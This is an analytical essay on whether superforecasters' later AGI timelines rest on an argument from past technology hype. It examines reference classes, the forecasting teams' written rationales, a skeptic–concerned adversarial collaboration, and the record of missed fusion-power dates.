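# Past Technology Hype as a Base Rate in Generalist Forecasters' AI Timelines

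## Base rates, reference classes and the argument from past hype

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. Insiders, meaning people who build advanced AI or lead a company that does, often give early dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some leaders of frontier laboratories put AGI one to four years away. Generalist forecasters, who predict events across many subjects and do not specialise in AI, have tended to give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 superforecasters, the generalists with the best accuracy records, gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a median date of 2047.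 The survey defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

People who doubt early AI timelines often use the argument from past hype. They say that enthusiasts made similarly confident promises about fusion power, nanotechnology, blockchain and earlier waves of AI, and that the results came late or not at all. They conclude that the new promises deserve little credence too.

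The argument from past hype is a response to predictions like Elon Musk's. In May 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, head of product at Google AI Studio, asked Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, how long it would be until AGI. "Next year," Musk replied. By late 2025 he was talking about 2026, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) pointed out. A team of generalist forecasters had already given the standard answer to such predictions in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. They remarked that "previous bold claims on impending AGI" had not worked out, and named the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reproduces their comment.

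### The outside view and the inside view

The ideas behind that answer come from psychology. In a 1979 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people regularly underestimate how long their own projects will take because they focus on the particulars of the project and neglect how similar projects turned out. They advised forecasters to choose a set of similar cases and look at the spread of outcomes, then make an intuitive estimate and judge how reliable such estimates usually are. The less reliable they are, the further the forecaster should move the estimate towards the average of the set. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a scholar of business strategy, called focusing on the particulars the "inside view" and drawing on similar cases the "outside view", and these names are still used.

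Forecasters take the *inside view* when they reason from the details and causes of the case at hand, and the *outside view* when they reason from how similar cases turned out. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to learn from, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question.

Suppose a couple planning a new kitchen lists the jobs, allows two days for the plumbing and a week for the cabinets, and arrives at five weeks in all. This estimate, based on their own plan, is the inside view. They then learn that 15 of the last 20 kitchens in their neighbourhood took longer than eight weeks. The base rate for running past eight weeks is therefore 75%, and five weeks now looks optimistic. The count already includes whatever delayed the neighbours, such as late tiles, a leak or a builder with flu, so the couple does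 not have to guess what will go wrong.

### What the superforecasters' record covers

Forecasters trust the outside view partly because of work by the social scientist Philip Tetlock. Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts on questions such as whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that the experts often did no better than chance and that the more famous ones tended to do worse. That finding makes it easier to dismiss a famous chief executive's predictions about AI, though Tetlock's questions were about politics, not engineering.

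Tetlock's team then entered a forecasting competition that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2010. The team beat the other entrants, and its forecasts were reportedly 30% more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and his collaborators called the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters". Good Judgment Inc, which hosts open forecasting tournaments, has since certified a few others, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains.

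Base rates suit the questions in these tournaments. Elections, coups and ceasefires recur, so a forecaster can estimate whether a particular leader will fall within a year by counting how often leaders in a similar position have fallen. The reference class is usually large, and the conditions that produced the past cases mostly still hold when the forecast comes due. Forecasters also learn the answer within months, so they can find out whether they rely on the base rate too much or too little.

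The same habits carry over to some questions about technology. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, had to predict what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027. The share at the end of 2024 was 0.27%. Mayland read about how quickly other technologies had spread, decided that robotaxis were near the start of the steep part of the usual S-shaped curve, and assumed the share would roughly double every year. Three doublings gave a median forecast of about 2.2%, while the median expert on the same panel said 7.3%. Mayland suspected that the experts had given too little thought to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. The forecast combined the two views by taking the shape of the curve from earlier technologies and the speed from data on robotaxis themselves.

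This method is harder to apply to AGI. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, told Henshall that superforecasters have been reasonably accurate up to about two years ahead, but that nobody knows whether they do as well on longer-range questions such as when AGI will arrive. Hadshar adds that superforecasters have mainly been tested on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and that there is limited evidence their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to events unlike those of the past. Karger gave a reason for deferring to specialists instead in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Superforecasters earned their record in "regular times", he said, and it may be a poor guide if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it.

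The insiders cannot point to a better forecasting record. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which anyone could calibrate a method. A superforecaster's doubts about AGI therefore deserve consideration because the person has good habits and a proven record on other subjects, not because they have forecast the arrival of many comparable technologies and mostly been right.

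### The argument in premises

The argument from past hype is easy to agree with but hard to check when it is stated loosely. It has three premises and a conclusion, and each needs different evidence.

1. **Insiders predict that AGI will arrive soon.** Henshall gives several examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and in August 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected that "human-level" AI could be two to three years away. Checking this premise means looking at what company leaders forecast, what they meant by AGI and what they stood to gain.
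2. **Similar predictions about similar technologies mostly failed.** The test is to set dated promises about fusion, nanotechnology, blockchain and earlier AI against what happened, and then to look for technologies that arrived sooner than forecast. Without those early arrivals, "mostly" has no denominator.
3. **AI is relevantly similar to those technologies.** Here the evidence is the behaviour of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. The test is whether it still resembled an overhyped technology, one that fell far short of prominent predictions by the dates those predictions gave, after years of measured progress.
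4. **So the insiders' prediction deserves little credence.** To judge this conclusion, a forecaster has to turn the class into a probability, decide how far an insider's word should shift it, and finally compare the resulting forecasts with events.

The conclusion applies only to a prediction with a specific date. Someone can accept the conclusion and still expect AGI later in the century, as the median superforecaster did in 2026.

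Herbert Simon's failed prediction about AI is evidence of how well AI pioneers predict, but it does not make AGI in 2028 any less likely. In 1960 Simon, who later won the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Henshall discusses that failure alongside Legg's estimate and grants that it is tempting to dismiss Legg too. If insiders' dates carry no information, a forecaster should ignore them and use the probability that the other evidence supports, which might be low or high.

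Henshall then cites some of that other evidence. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 language model, scored 213 out of 400 on the bar exam for US lawyers, in the bottom 10% of human candidates. Months later, GPT-4 scored 298, in the top 10%. This is inside-view evidence, and a record of broken promises about fusion does not cancel it. Dismissing it requires a further argument, such as that exam scores also overstated practical usefulness in earlier AI booms.

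### The reference class problem

The couple with the kitchen now hires a builder and checks the builder's history. Three of the builder's last ten jobs ran past eight weeks, which gives a base rate of 30%, compared with 75% for the neighbourhood. Both counts are correct, and the couple's kitchen belongs to both classes. This builder's kitchens in old houses would be the closest match, but there may be only one. Narrowing a class makes its cases more like the one at hand but can leave too few of them to support a percentage. The *reference class problem* is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the outside view includes no rule for choosing among them.

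The choice of reference class is much wider for AGI. An insider's forecast of AGI belongs with predictions by technology executives, predictions by AI researchers since the 1950s, and claims about inventions that would transform the economy. It also belongs with short-range software forecasts by people who can see the next version running in their own laboratory. There is no reason to expect these classes to share a base rate.

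The class of "overhyped technologies" is useless for forecasting AI because it includes only technologies that disappointed, which makes its base rate of disappointment 100%. A usable class has to be defined by features that people could see at the time, such as a builder's public promise of delivery within ten years, and it has to include the promises that came true.

Mayland met the problem on another of the panel's questions, about when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them. The interviewer suggested a base rate of about one solution every 25 years. Mayland disagreed, since the problems are much older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equation, which describes the flow of fluids, dates from 1822,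 and Mayland estimated that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average, with only one solved. So even a single, undisputed record gave two very different base rates, depending on whether one counts from the announcement of the prizes or from the origin of the problems.

Neither figure influenced Mayland's forecast as much as a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hyperbole, and described the forecaster's role at that point as "a bullshit filter, essentially". Mayland largely believed the remark and gave 40% for 2030, about twice the superforecasters' median of 20.5%. Mayland had expected the other forecasters to give the remark more weight, but acknowledged that the Clay institute's rules, which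 require a wait of at least two years after publication, might have lowered their forecasts.

The choice of comparison can also sway people who have no stake in the answer. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a survey in which several hundred members of the public put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. The researchers then showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a follow-up, several people picked the lowest number still on it. The result shows how much an answer can depend on the comparisons presented with the question, though it does not bear directly on timelines because the list gave people a scale for small probabilities rather than a reference class for AI.

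All this supports a serious objection to the argument from past hype. Somebody who groups AI with fusion, and not with aviation or the mobile phone, must have a reason, perhaps that both fusion and AGI need a scientific breakthrough that funding cannot guarantee by a given date. That reason is an inside view, because it is a claim about how AI works and what is holding it back. On this objection, forecasters who take the outside view still make the disputed judgement, but they make it earlier, when they choose the reference class. Readers are less likely to notice it there, and the forecasters then present the result as neutral history.

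Defenders of the outside view can concede most of this and reply that an explicit class is at least open to criticism. Once a forecaster writes down the class, other people can check the count, add missing cases and ask why a given technology is on the list. Mayland's disagreement with the interviewer took only a few sentences because a rate of one in 25 years is specific enough to dispute. A critic has nothing specific to correct in a bare feeling that AGI is far off. Forecasters can also try several defensible classes and see whether they give similar answers. If they don't, the history is too ambiguous to support the forecast by itself.

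The reply justifies using reference classes, but they still depend on judgements about AI, and criticism that eliminates bad classes may leave several reasonable ones with different base rates. A forecaster who cites past hype against an insider's date therefore needs two things that the short version of the argument leaves out: a list of the past cases, including the successes, and a reason for thinking that AI belongs among them.

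## Finding the argument in forecasters' written reasons

Generalist forecasters have made the argument from past hype in writing, so we can check whether they also listed past cases and gave a reason for counting AI among them. Much of the written record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Teams in the tournament explicitly appealed to past failures several times, but these were almost always failures to predict AI. In the published rationales on timelines, nobody cites fusion, nanotechnology or blockchain as a precedent.

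### The tournament and its forecasts

The XPT's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams. Each team wrote a *rationale*, a summary of its members' main arguments for higher and lower numbers. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. The organisers also gave prizes for good rationales, hoping that persuasive reasons would make others' forecasts more accurate.

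Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Participants then answered a follow-up survey between November and February, without prizes or team discussion, so some of them may have tried ChatGPT before they replied. The main results on timelines were these medians:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
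| 90% range for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% | 25% |
| World growth above 15% in a year, by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 3.8% | 16% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind employers set in interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. The follow-up survey used a much more demanding definition of AGI, which required either cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation by AI. The organisers used the judgement of Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligence,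 to settle a question that has no agreed test.

Different definitions account for some of the spread in the table, but the forecasters were also inconsistent. Superforecasters who answered both questions gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but then only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% had put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. The experts were inconsistent in the same way. Any single figure quoted as "the superforecasters' timeline" is therefore one of several they gave.

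Not all generalist forecasters expected a long wait. Hadshar also lists a January 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, a group of competitive forecasters, who gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable person with experts on call. The 1% forecast was for a different event, Bostrom affirming AGI, but the gap between 31% and 1% is large enough to show that people with good forecasting habits can disagree about AI.

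### What the teams wrote about past predictions

Hadshar quotes the rationales by team number. Team 336 made the shortest version of the argument, the remark about Ray Kurzweil's failed claims. The team used it twice, once on whether AI would cause human extinction and once on whether Bostrom would affirm AGI. Team 340 applied the argument to the whole field, writing that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred towards "extreme optimism" and that their forecasts should be taken with a grain of salt, "as should all expert forecasts". Two members of team 342 objected to giving much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, partly because of what they called a track record of incorrect predictions.

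Team 337 was more careful. It wrote that past predictions about present-day technology had generally, but not always, been too optimistic about the pace of progress, and judged that AI predictions had mostly been on the optimistic side. It cited a Wikipedia page that collects past predictions about AI and a list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Of the teams Hadshar quotes, this one came closest to providing the list of cases that the argument needs. The evidence is still thin, because the team gave no count of hits and misses, and one author's predictions for a single year are not a fair sample of past predictions.

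On the Bostrom question, the same team took the lower probabilities seriously partly because predictions are usually too optimistic. Those probabilities were close to zero by 2030, between 15% and 40% by 2050, and around 70% by 2100. The forecasters who relied on past failures used them to rule out AGI in the next few years, but still thought it more likely than not this century.

Members of team 341 were divided over the argument. A few had median dates less than ten years away because of the models that laboratories had released in the previous year or two. Others took what the team called the long view, reasoning that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions over that time had failed to allow for the obstacles. The team thought this was the main difference between its early and late forecasters. Because the forecasters were describing their own disagreement,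 this is good evidence that past hype mattered to at least one group's dates.

Team 343 used history differently, to reason about how much work remained. It wrote that with driverless cars, the first 90% of the problem takes about 10% of the effort, and each further step brings a smaller return. The tournament's definition of advanced AI required a system to do well on four demanding tests at once, so a forecaster who projected forward from early successes could badly underestimate the remaining work. The team also recalled that earlier approaches to machine learning had greatly expanded what computers could do and then run into their limits. Forecasters can't tell from an early trend where progress will slow, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth.

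Team 340's point and team 343's support different conclusions. Experts' habit of naming early dates is only a reason to give their dates less weight. The analogy with driverless cars is evidence about AI itself, so it would lower the probability of AGI by 2030 even if no expert had predicted AGI by then. It can also be tested, because it implies that progress should slow as systems approach full reliability. The S-curve argument is harder to test, because a forecaster could have made it in any year since deep learning took off. Team 343 admitted that nobody can tell in advance where the curve will bend, which weakens predictions of an early stall as much as predictions of endless growth.

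Past failure was also only one of many reasons to expect a late date. Other teams thought AI would need a scientific breakthrough, that training data would run short, or that spending on computing power could not keep rising so fast. Some mentioned war, recession or deliberate slowdowns. The rationales do not show how many members accepted each argument or how many years it added, so nobody can say what the median of 2060 would have been without the appeals to history.

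### The replies the teams recorded

Each rationale had to cover both sides, so the teams also recorded objections to the argument from past hype. Team 343 noted that machine-learning research had recently reached milestones sooner than people expected, and that researchers had long defined tasks that seemed impossible and then accomplished them within a decade or two. Like the argument from past hype, this objection compares predictions with outcomes, but it supports the opposite conclusion. The team also cautioned that although progress in particular domains had outpaced many expert forecasts, an AI for one domain is not AGI.

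Both records can be accurate, since people may have been too optimistic about when machines would match human intelligence in general and too pessimistic about particular tests a few years off. A forecaster then has to decide which kind of prediction "AGI by 2030" resembles. In 2022, someone who thought existing methods needed only more computing power would have seen it as a forecast about the next few models, while someone who thought a breakthrough was missing would have grouped it with the failed promises of earlier decades. Neither record is enough to answer that question, and the teams did not try to answer it by counting.

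Team 341 cited several signs that expectations had been too low. Gato, a single DeepMind model that handled many different tasks, had surprised observers, including forecasters on the public site Metaculus. Their median date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. Team 337 mentioned a criticism that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology, and other forecasters replied that people impressed by the latest models were anchoring on the recent past. Surprise at a new model is still better evidence than being impressed by it, because surprise means that progress was faster than someone had forecast. But the six-year shift was a change in expectations, which had also risen in earlier AI booms.

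The team also cited a survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The median respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 45 years in the 2016 survey and in 37 years in the newer one. The team described this as a timeline that had shortened by eight years in six. Most of that change is just the time that passed between the surveys, since the predicted date moved only from 2061 to 2059. But even a fixed date counts against the view that AGI is always the same distance away, because on that view the predicted date should have become about six years later.

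One team cited Kurzweil as an example of failed hype, while Team 341 treated him as an authority. Team 341 named him and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a detailed model of AI timelines, as people who had thought about the subject at length. It said that deferring to them somewhat might be wise without strong arguments to the contrary. The quoted passages do not include the share of Kurzweil's dated predictions that came true, which a reader would need to choose between the two views.

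Some forecasters doubted their own side. Team 336, which had cited the failed claims, also warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate" near-term advances. The prizes rewarded persuasion, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

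### Which technologies the forecasters named

The only disappointing technologies in the timeline rationales that Hadshar quotes are earlier forms of AI and driverless cars, which are an application of AI. The rationales don't mention fusion, and the closest they come to blockchain is team 341's remark that "crypto miners" seeking computing power might someday attack AI systems. Quantum computing has also attracted grand promises, but the teams mentioned it as something that might make AI arrive sooner, rather than as an example of hype.

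Nanotechnology does come up when forecasters discuss what AI might do to people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 follow-up project in which the institute brought skeptics and worried specialists together. The two sides argued about whether an advanced AI could build lethal nanomachines, which the skeptics thought unlikely before 2100. Their doubt was about nanotechnology's future, and nobody in those exchanges reasoned that AI must be oversold because nanotechnology once was.

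Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. For a robotaxi forecast on that panel, Dan Mayland drew a growth curve from past technologies, rather than a list of failures as a critic of hype would. When Mayland did worry about hype, it was over a single remark by Demis Hassabis, not a class of technologies.

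The XPT teams wrote that people have been predicting AI for 75 years and have usually been too early. These documents therefore don't support the claim that superforecasters dismissed AGI because fusion never arrived. Past AI predictions are probably the better comparison for judging an AI forecast, since they concern the same goal, but they form a small reference class of a few waves of enthusiasm about quite different methods. Somebody who wants to add fusion and blockchain may have good reasons to, but has to supply those reasons and cannot attribute them to the superforecasters.

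### Peter McCluskey's account

A rationale records the arguments that a team was willing to put its name to, which may differ from what its members privately thought. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, later wrote that many superforecasters saw the latest advances as "the same kind of hype that led to prior disappointments with AI". McCluskey disagreed, but reported finding no way to get them to look closely enough at the technology to understand why.

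McCluskey thought the process did not help. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, although most of the useful discussion was over after a couple of weeks, and the organisers spread people's attention over 59 questions. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few real disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey had one clear success, with a forecaster who thought it a deep mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. After McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, the forecaster began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had similar doubts about other problems but never described them.

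McCluskey could see how the skeptics had reached their view. Someone who followed AI through news headlines would see 75 years of overstatement, with the goal always about 30 years off. McCluskey claimed that the industry had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it, but rightly granted that industries rarely make this change quickly. Given that base rate, McCluskey's position starts out as the less likely one and needs specific evidence about AI to overcome this.

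This is one participant's recollection of people on the other side of the disagreement. McCluskey wrote "many" without giving a number, and may have misread colleagues who had better reasons than they managed to express. Another participant complained of the reverse, that most people on the worried side had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Still, McCluskey's account fits what team 341 wrote about its own members, including the figure of 75 years.

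McCluskey's account also describes a stronger belief than most of the rationales do. Team 340 distrusted experts' dates, while the superforecasters in his account distrusted the progress itself. A forecaster who believes that the latest results are mostly hype will discount the next results as well. This form of the argument is hard to change through discussion, but it is the one that measurement can test most directly, by showing whether systems keep doing more.

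### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to identify what divides them. It was trying to find out why the two sides in the tournament had persuaded each other so little. There were 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by people in the effective altruism movement. The groups read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

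The skeptics and the concerned group forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several forecasters who lowered their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the debate, such as new government attention to AI. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

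Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed mainly about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance of a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people, citing self-driving cars as the example.

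Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to differences that went beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics argued that humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, that complex changes take a long time, and that a forecast depending on many steps usually fails at one of them. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves. One concerned participant, called Wesley in the report, compared the situation to a car that keeps accelerating while the driver can still steer. A forecaster who says that the car has not crashed yet is right about the past, but that gives little reassurance about the future. Blake, a skeptic, accepted the comparison up to a point,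 but answered that the concerned group was predicting a crash between two particular mile markers.

Participants' historical reference classes included the Industrial Revolution, the rate at which species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived, growth from new technologies in other periods, and earlier fears about destructive technology, such as the Y2K computer bug. These support very different expectations. The Industrial Revolution shows that a technology can remake the world economy, while more recent growth makes 15% in a year look far-fetched. One concerned participant cut a forecast of catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5% after checking the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction and finding it less bleak than expected.

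Y2K is an example in an argument about false alarms. Blake grouped it with fears of a "population bomb" and the scare over Halley's Comet, and thought that such theories can usefully point out risks but usually fail because the world is too complex for them. If that is right, catastrophe is less likely. The argument has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, because a technology can arrive on time and turn out harmless.

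The skeptics came closer to the argument from past hype when they discussed how technologies spread. Blake observed that new inventions had often prompted predictions of the death of old ones, which persisted because people were more attached to them than forecasters had expected. Another skeptic, Ash, suggested that for a technology to be widely available by 2030, its consumer market should already have started. Virtual reality might pass that test, unless it fell into "a pit of despair and neglect", but humanoid robots of the kind people imagine would not. Ash's rule is more useful than a general suspicion of hype because it gives forecasters something specific to check. However, it works better for products that people must buy and learn to use than for predicting when a laboratory will first build a capable system.

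In one exchange, a forecaster did name past technologies, which led to a debate about what limits research. Kim, a skeptic, doubted that AGI would rapidly speed up its own development, because many technologies had helped to improve themselves without explosive progress. Books spread the knowledge needed to print more books, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that the supply of people inventing things had always limited growth, and that digital minds would remove this limit because companies could add them much faster than a human population can grow. Kim answered that Google already had the money to hire many more AI researchers and chose not to.

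Others in the concerned group rejected this use of history. Wesley thought that reference classes were less useful here than they usually are in forecasting. Pascal argued that base rates would not help much if AGI proved transformative enough to produce growth of 15% a year. Pascal's argument is a reason not to use ordinary growth rates to forecast the effects of such an AI once it exists, but it is not evidence that one is coming soon.

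Yet Rosenberg and colleagues write that the concerned group knew people had often predicted huge social changes from technologies that turned out to be relatively unimportant. The skeptics knew that no reference class was perfect and that major changes sometimes happen quickly. The researchers' summary of the concerned group's attitude does not list the technologies. If it is accurate, both sides broadly accepted the argument's second premise, that similar predictions have often failed, but disagreed about the third, that AI is similar enough for those failures to count.

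More expert testimony would not have settled the matter. The researchers asked participants how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates of catastrophe. Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. All eight concerned participants who answered would have become less worried, but most of the skeptics would not have changed their forecasts. One skeptic, Gus, said that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently and had not convinced him so far, so a change in their views was not obviously a reason to change his. If the skeptics had distrusted these researchers only for exaggerating, they should have found good news from them unusually credible. Their indifference suggests a broader doubt about how the alignment researchers reason, although a forecaster who starts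 at 0.1% also has little room to lower the estimate.

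## Checking the comparison with fusion, nanotechnology and blockchain

To justify comparing AI with fusion, nanotechnology or blockchain, a forecaster has to find out what people promised for each technology and by when, what had arrived by 2022 and by 2026, why it fell short, and whether AI shares the feature that held it back.

The three technologies fell short for different reasons. Physicists and engineers spent decades trying to build a fusion power plant but had not solved the engineering problems by 2026. Most nanotechnology funding went to materials science and chemistry under the same name instead of the original goal. Blockchain software mostly worked, but few companies needed it.

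### Fusion's missed dates

A fusion power plant would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the reaction that powers the sun. In August 1955, while presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy" in a controlled way within two decades. The think tank Gateway House quotes the speech. Time's *The Atomic Future*, written that month, reported that he predicted useful electric power from fusion by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted it was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project.

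IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024) explains that the early optimists about fusion had a precedent. Engineers had built a fission reactor four years after the discovery of fission, and had developed the hydrogen bomb in under three years. In effect, the fusion researchers took an outside view with these two nuclear technologies as the reference class, and it badly misled them.

Later promises were often more official and more detailed:

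| Year | Promise | Date promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Lyman Spitzer of Princeton plans a prototype power reactor, if early tests succeed | About 1961 |
| 1955 | Bhabha predicts controlled fusion | 1975 |
| 1976 | US researchers plan a demonstration plant, with the date depending on funding | 1990 to 2005 |
| 1980 | Congress calls for a demonstration reactor | 2000 |
| 1997 | Designers of ITER, an international test reactor, set a completion date | 2008 |

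None of these machines arrived on time. By 2024, ITER's projected completion date was 2035, and its design was smaller than the original. Some people also lowered their expectations quickly. *When fusion was almost there* (Arnoux, 2014) describes a demonstration that General Electric staged at the 1964 New York World's Fair, with a flash and a loud bang every few minutes. Many visitors left convinced that fusion electricity was close. A year later, the company reviewed its research and concluded that an economically successful plant was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

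Fusion was delayed partly because researchers did not understand *plasma*, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens. Spitzer had assumed that its particles would behave independently and flow smoothly along magnetic field lines, but in the first machines the plasma churned and escaped. In 1957 British researchers announced that they had achieved fusion, then withdrew the claim within months because a few stray fast particles had produced misleading readings.

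Fusion's defenders also blame a lack of money. The 1976 plans came with a warning that funding at the existing level would never produce a demonstration plant, a scenario that people now call "fusion never". US spending on fusion peaked in 1984 and then fell below that level. Since the plans depended on funding that never came, they are not clearly a broken promise. But a lack of funding doesn't explain the problems with projects that governments did pay for. Three large machines in the US, Europe and Japan missed their energy targets in the 1980s. The US National Ignition Facility (NIF), which fires lasers at fuel pellets, opened in 2009, seven years late and at almost twice the planned cost, and took another 13 years to reach its goal. A lack of money explains much of the slow progress after the 1980s, but the earlier failures were mainly due to the physics.

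In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the common joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and fitted curves to the waiting times given in them. The fitted wait was 19.3 years in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023, which gives expected dates of roughly 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The date slipped by almost 30 years and then held steady for a decade, as one would expect if forecasters had finally understood how much work was left.

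The data are too weak to support much confidence in that reading. The researchers counted jokes as forecasts, reasoning that people who repeat a joke share its sentiment. They also recorded a 50-year forecast from a book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. A straight-line trend through the waiting times was not statistically significant, although the more flexible curves were.

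### A measure that improved for decades

Fusion researchers could measure their progress, which makes the missed dates more instructive. In 1955, the British engineer J.D. Lawson worked out how hot and dense fusion fuel has to be and how long it has to hold its heat. The *triple product* multiplies the density *n*, the temperature *T* and the confinement time *τ*, which measures how long the plasma keeps its energy.

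The formula comes from comparing heating with heat loss. In a plasma of deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, the reactions supply heat at a rate of *n²RE*/4. Here *R* measures how readily the nuclei react at a given temperature, and *E* is the energy that each reaction leaves in the plasma. Heat escapes at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*. The plasma can keep itself hot when the heating at least matches the loss, which gives:

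*nTτ* ≥ 12*T²*/(*RE*)

The right-hand side changes fairly little between about 100 and 200 million degrees, the temperature range that matters most, so researchers can use the triple product to compare very different machines.

Fusion's triple product rose rapidly from the 1960s to the 1990s and less steadily afterwards, according to *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021), though laser fusion made a recent jump. The record for a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic machine that most countries adopted around 1970, still dates from 1996. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) also shows that a higher triple product doesn't always mean a higher energy gain. A Princeton machine set the record partly by reaching exceptionally high temperatures, but the European machine JET achieved the best energy gain of any tokamak a year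 later with a lower triple product.

In laser fusion, the triple product eventually stopped being a useful measure of progress. NIF's best shots had lower triple products than some earlier ones because the burning fuel blew itself apart sooner. On 5 December 2022, NIF released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered to the target, making this the first controlled experiment to pass breakeven and meeting the US National Academies' definition of ignition. By April 2025 the gain had reached 4.13.

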